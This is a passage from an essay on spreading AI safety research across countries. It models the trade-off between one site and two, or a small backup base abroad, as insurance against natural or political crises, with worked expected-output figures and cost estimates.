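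China is a different case because it already has many safety researchers. *Dorms for AI Safety*, whose author lives in both London and Beijing, describes China's lack of a central hub as regrettable. A hub there would mainly bring existing researchers together and give newcomers somewhere to start.

Distance can also help researchers think independently. *AI Safety's Berkeley Bubble* argues that people in the Bay Area cluster are too similar and too deferential to notice each other's mistakes. British and Californian researchers have somewhat different priorities, and each group can criticise the other. But a new hub whose founders, money and teaching materials all come from Berkeley might just repeat Berkeley's opinions.

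Governments' need for advice is a stronger reason to spread research over several countries. A minister in Seoul or Ottawa is more likely to listen to researchers who live in the country and can meet at short notice. A country with its own experts also does not have to take on trust what an American company or the US government says. Several governments have set up institutes partly to get advice from local researchers. The institutes' joint mission statement, published in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, includes helping governments to understand the risks of advanced AI.

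### One site or two?

The last argument for spreading out is insurance. Suppose that all the research happens at one site, which produces 1 unit of output over some period, and that there is a 10% chance of a crisis that destroys 80% of this output. The expected output is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92.

If the researchers are instead divided equally between two countries, each site has the same 10% risk independent of the other's, and working apart reduces everyone's output by 10%, then the expected output is 0.9 × 0.92 = 0.828. But the chance that crises hit both sites is only 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

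| | Chance with one site | Output with one site | Chance with two sites | Output with two sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crisis | 90% | 1.00 | 81% | 0.90 |
| Crisis at one of two sites | – | – | 18% | 0.54 |
| Crisis everywhere | 10% | 0.20 | 1% | 0.18 |
| Average | | 0.92 | | 0.828 |

With two sites, a crisis is nearly twice as likely to hit at least one of them, but it usually affects only half the researchers. The expected share of work lost to crises is therefore still 8%, and separation reduces the team's output further. If every unit of research is equally valuable, splitting the team is worse than keeping it together.

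It can be a good deal if losing nearly everything is much more than twice as bad as losing half. Let H be the extra harm done when output falls to about a fifth, beyond the value of the lost work itself. Splitting the team costs 0.092 in average output and lowers the chance of this harm by 9 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if

0.09 × H > 0.092,

or when H is greater than about 1.02. In other words, near-total loss must do additional harm worth at least a full period's research.

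How much harm a crisis does by stopping safety research in one place depends largely on whether AI development continues. If safety research stopped in California while companies elsewhere went on training more capable models, there might be nobody left to find a dangerous flaw in time. If the same crisis also closed the AI companies, the world would need less safety research until they reopened. An earthquake in San Francisco might stop both, while a government campaign against safety researchers would stop the research and let development continue. The case for spreading safety research over several countries as insurance is therefore stronger for political crises than for natural disasters.

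### When crises spread

Two sites offer less protection if the same crisis can hit both. If r is the correlation between their crises, the chance that both are hit is 0.01 + 0.09r. This is 1% with no correlation and 5.5% with a correlation of 0.5. At 5.5%, near-total loss must do about twice as much extra harm before splitting the team is worthwhile. With a correlation of 1, the second site provides no insurance.

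This is why a move from Berkeley to Peekskill would have done little to address MIRI's political fears. Brookings' *The case for promoting the geographic and social diffusion of AI development* recommends spreading AI work from a few coastal centres to more American regions. That may benefit those regions, but a change in federal visa rules would affect Iowa as much as California. London is safer from American politics, although the US government's June 2026 order on Anthropic's models also applied to non-Americans in London. A political crisis that disrupted research on those models in the United States would probably also disrupt it in London, but London research on open-weight models would be much less exposed.

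The loss of output from splitting researchers between two sites is just as uncertain. I chose 10% for illustration, and nobody seems to have measured the actual loss in AI safety. A second site can also make up for the loss by hiring people who would never have moved to the first. In the example, the workforce would have to grow by about 11% for the average output of two sites to match that of one. For the 604 technical researchers whom McAleese counted in 2025, that is about 67 more people, roughly half of what he estimates the field adds in a year. Several successful hubs could plausibly recruit that many, but only if they found new researchers rather than taking them from each other.

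The field as a whole already has some of this protection, though an organisation whose only office is in Berkeley has none. American organisations employ about 60% of the people on McAleese's list, so if every researcher produces the same amount, a crisis that destroyed 80% of American output would leave about 52% of the world's output.

### Keeping a second site ready

An organisation could keep nearly everyone at its main site, instead of dividing its staff equally, and maintain a small base abroad that could take many of them in a crisis. Suppose maintaining the base takes 2% of output every year and, if the main site is hit, total output falls only to 0.6 instead of 0.2, before subtracting that 2%. The base has its own 10% risk of being hit.

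| | Output without a crisis at the main site | Average output | Chance of near-total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 1.00 | 0.92 | 10% |
| Two equal sites | 0.90 or 0.54 | 0.828 | 1% |
| One main site and a small base | 0.98 | 0.936 | 1% |

The small base gives the same protection as the equal split and slightly raises average output. In this example it would be worth up to 3.6% of output, but only about 0.4% if the chance of a crisis at the main site were 1% instead of 10%. People who think an American crisis is very unlikely can therefore reasonably refuse to fund a base, unless they especially fear losing everything.

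For an organisation with MIRI's 2020 budget of about $7.4 million, 2% is roughly $150,000 a year. That might pay for a local employee, a desk in a shared office and a lawyer's help with registration and visas. By comparison, MIRI spent about $600,000 more than it expected in 2020, largely because it moved staff and took precautions against the pandemic.

Much of the preparation is paperwork. In the poll *Have your views on moving abroad changed in the last 12–24 months?*, Benevolent_Rain (2025) suggested that groups in stable democracies could write visa guides and host legal entities for American organisations. The poll was aimed at effective altruists, whose movement tries to do as much good as it can and provides much of the support for AI safety. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the poll omitted foreigners living in the United States, whom he considered the most interesting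 group. A guide written for American citizens may be least useful to them, because their right to enter a third country depends on their own passport.

A base also needs people who can help others settle there. Academics who fled Germany in 1933 later helped colleagues to follow them, and a few employees already living abroad could do the same by helping colleagues find homes, schools and jobs for their partners. The 0.6 in the example assumes that most of the staff could leave and would want to. An exit ban, a slow visa office, or the loss of compute or access to models could make the true figure much lower.

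Bau (2025), an essay on personal wealth drafted with Claude, recommends preparing enough to act quickly without planning one's whole life around the worst case. That is sensible for research organisations too, but a base abroad is more likely to survive budget cuts if it also does useful work in ordinary years. Before the pandemic, the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills and worked closely with MIRI, ran several workshops a year in Prague and trained Czech instructors to teach them. Its aim was to reach more people, but it also gained colleagues in another country who knew how to do the work.
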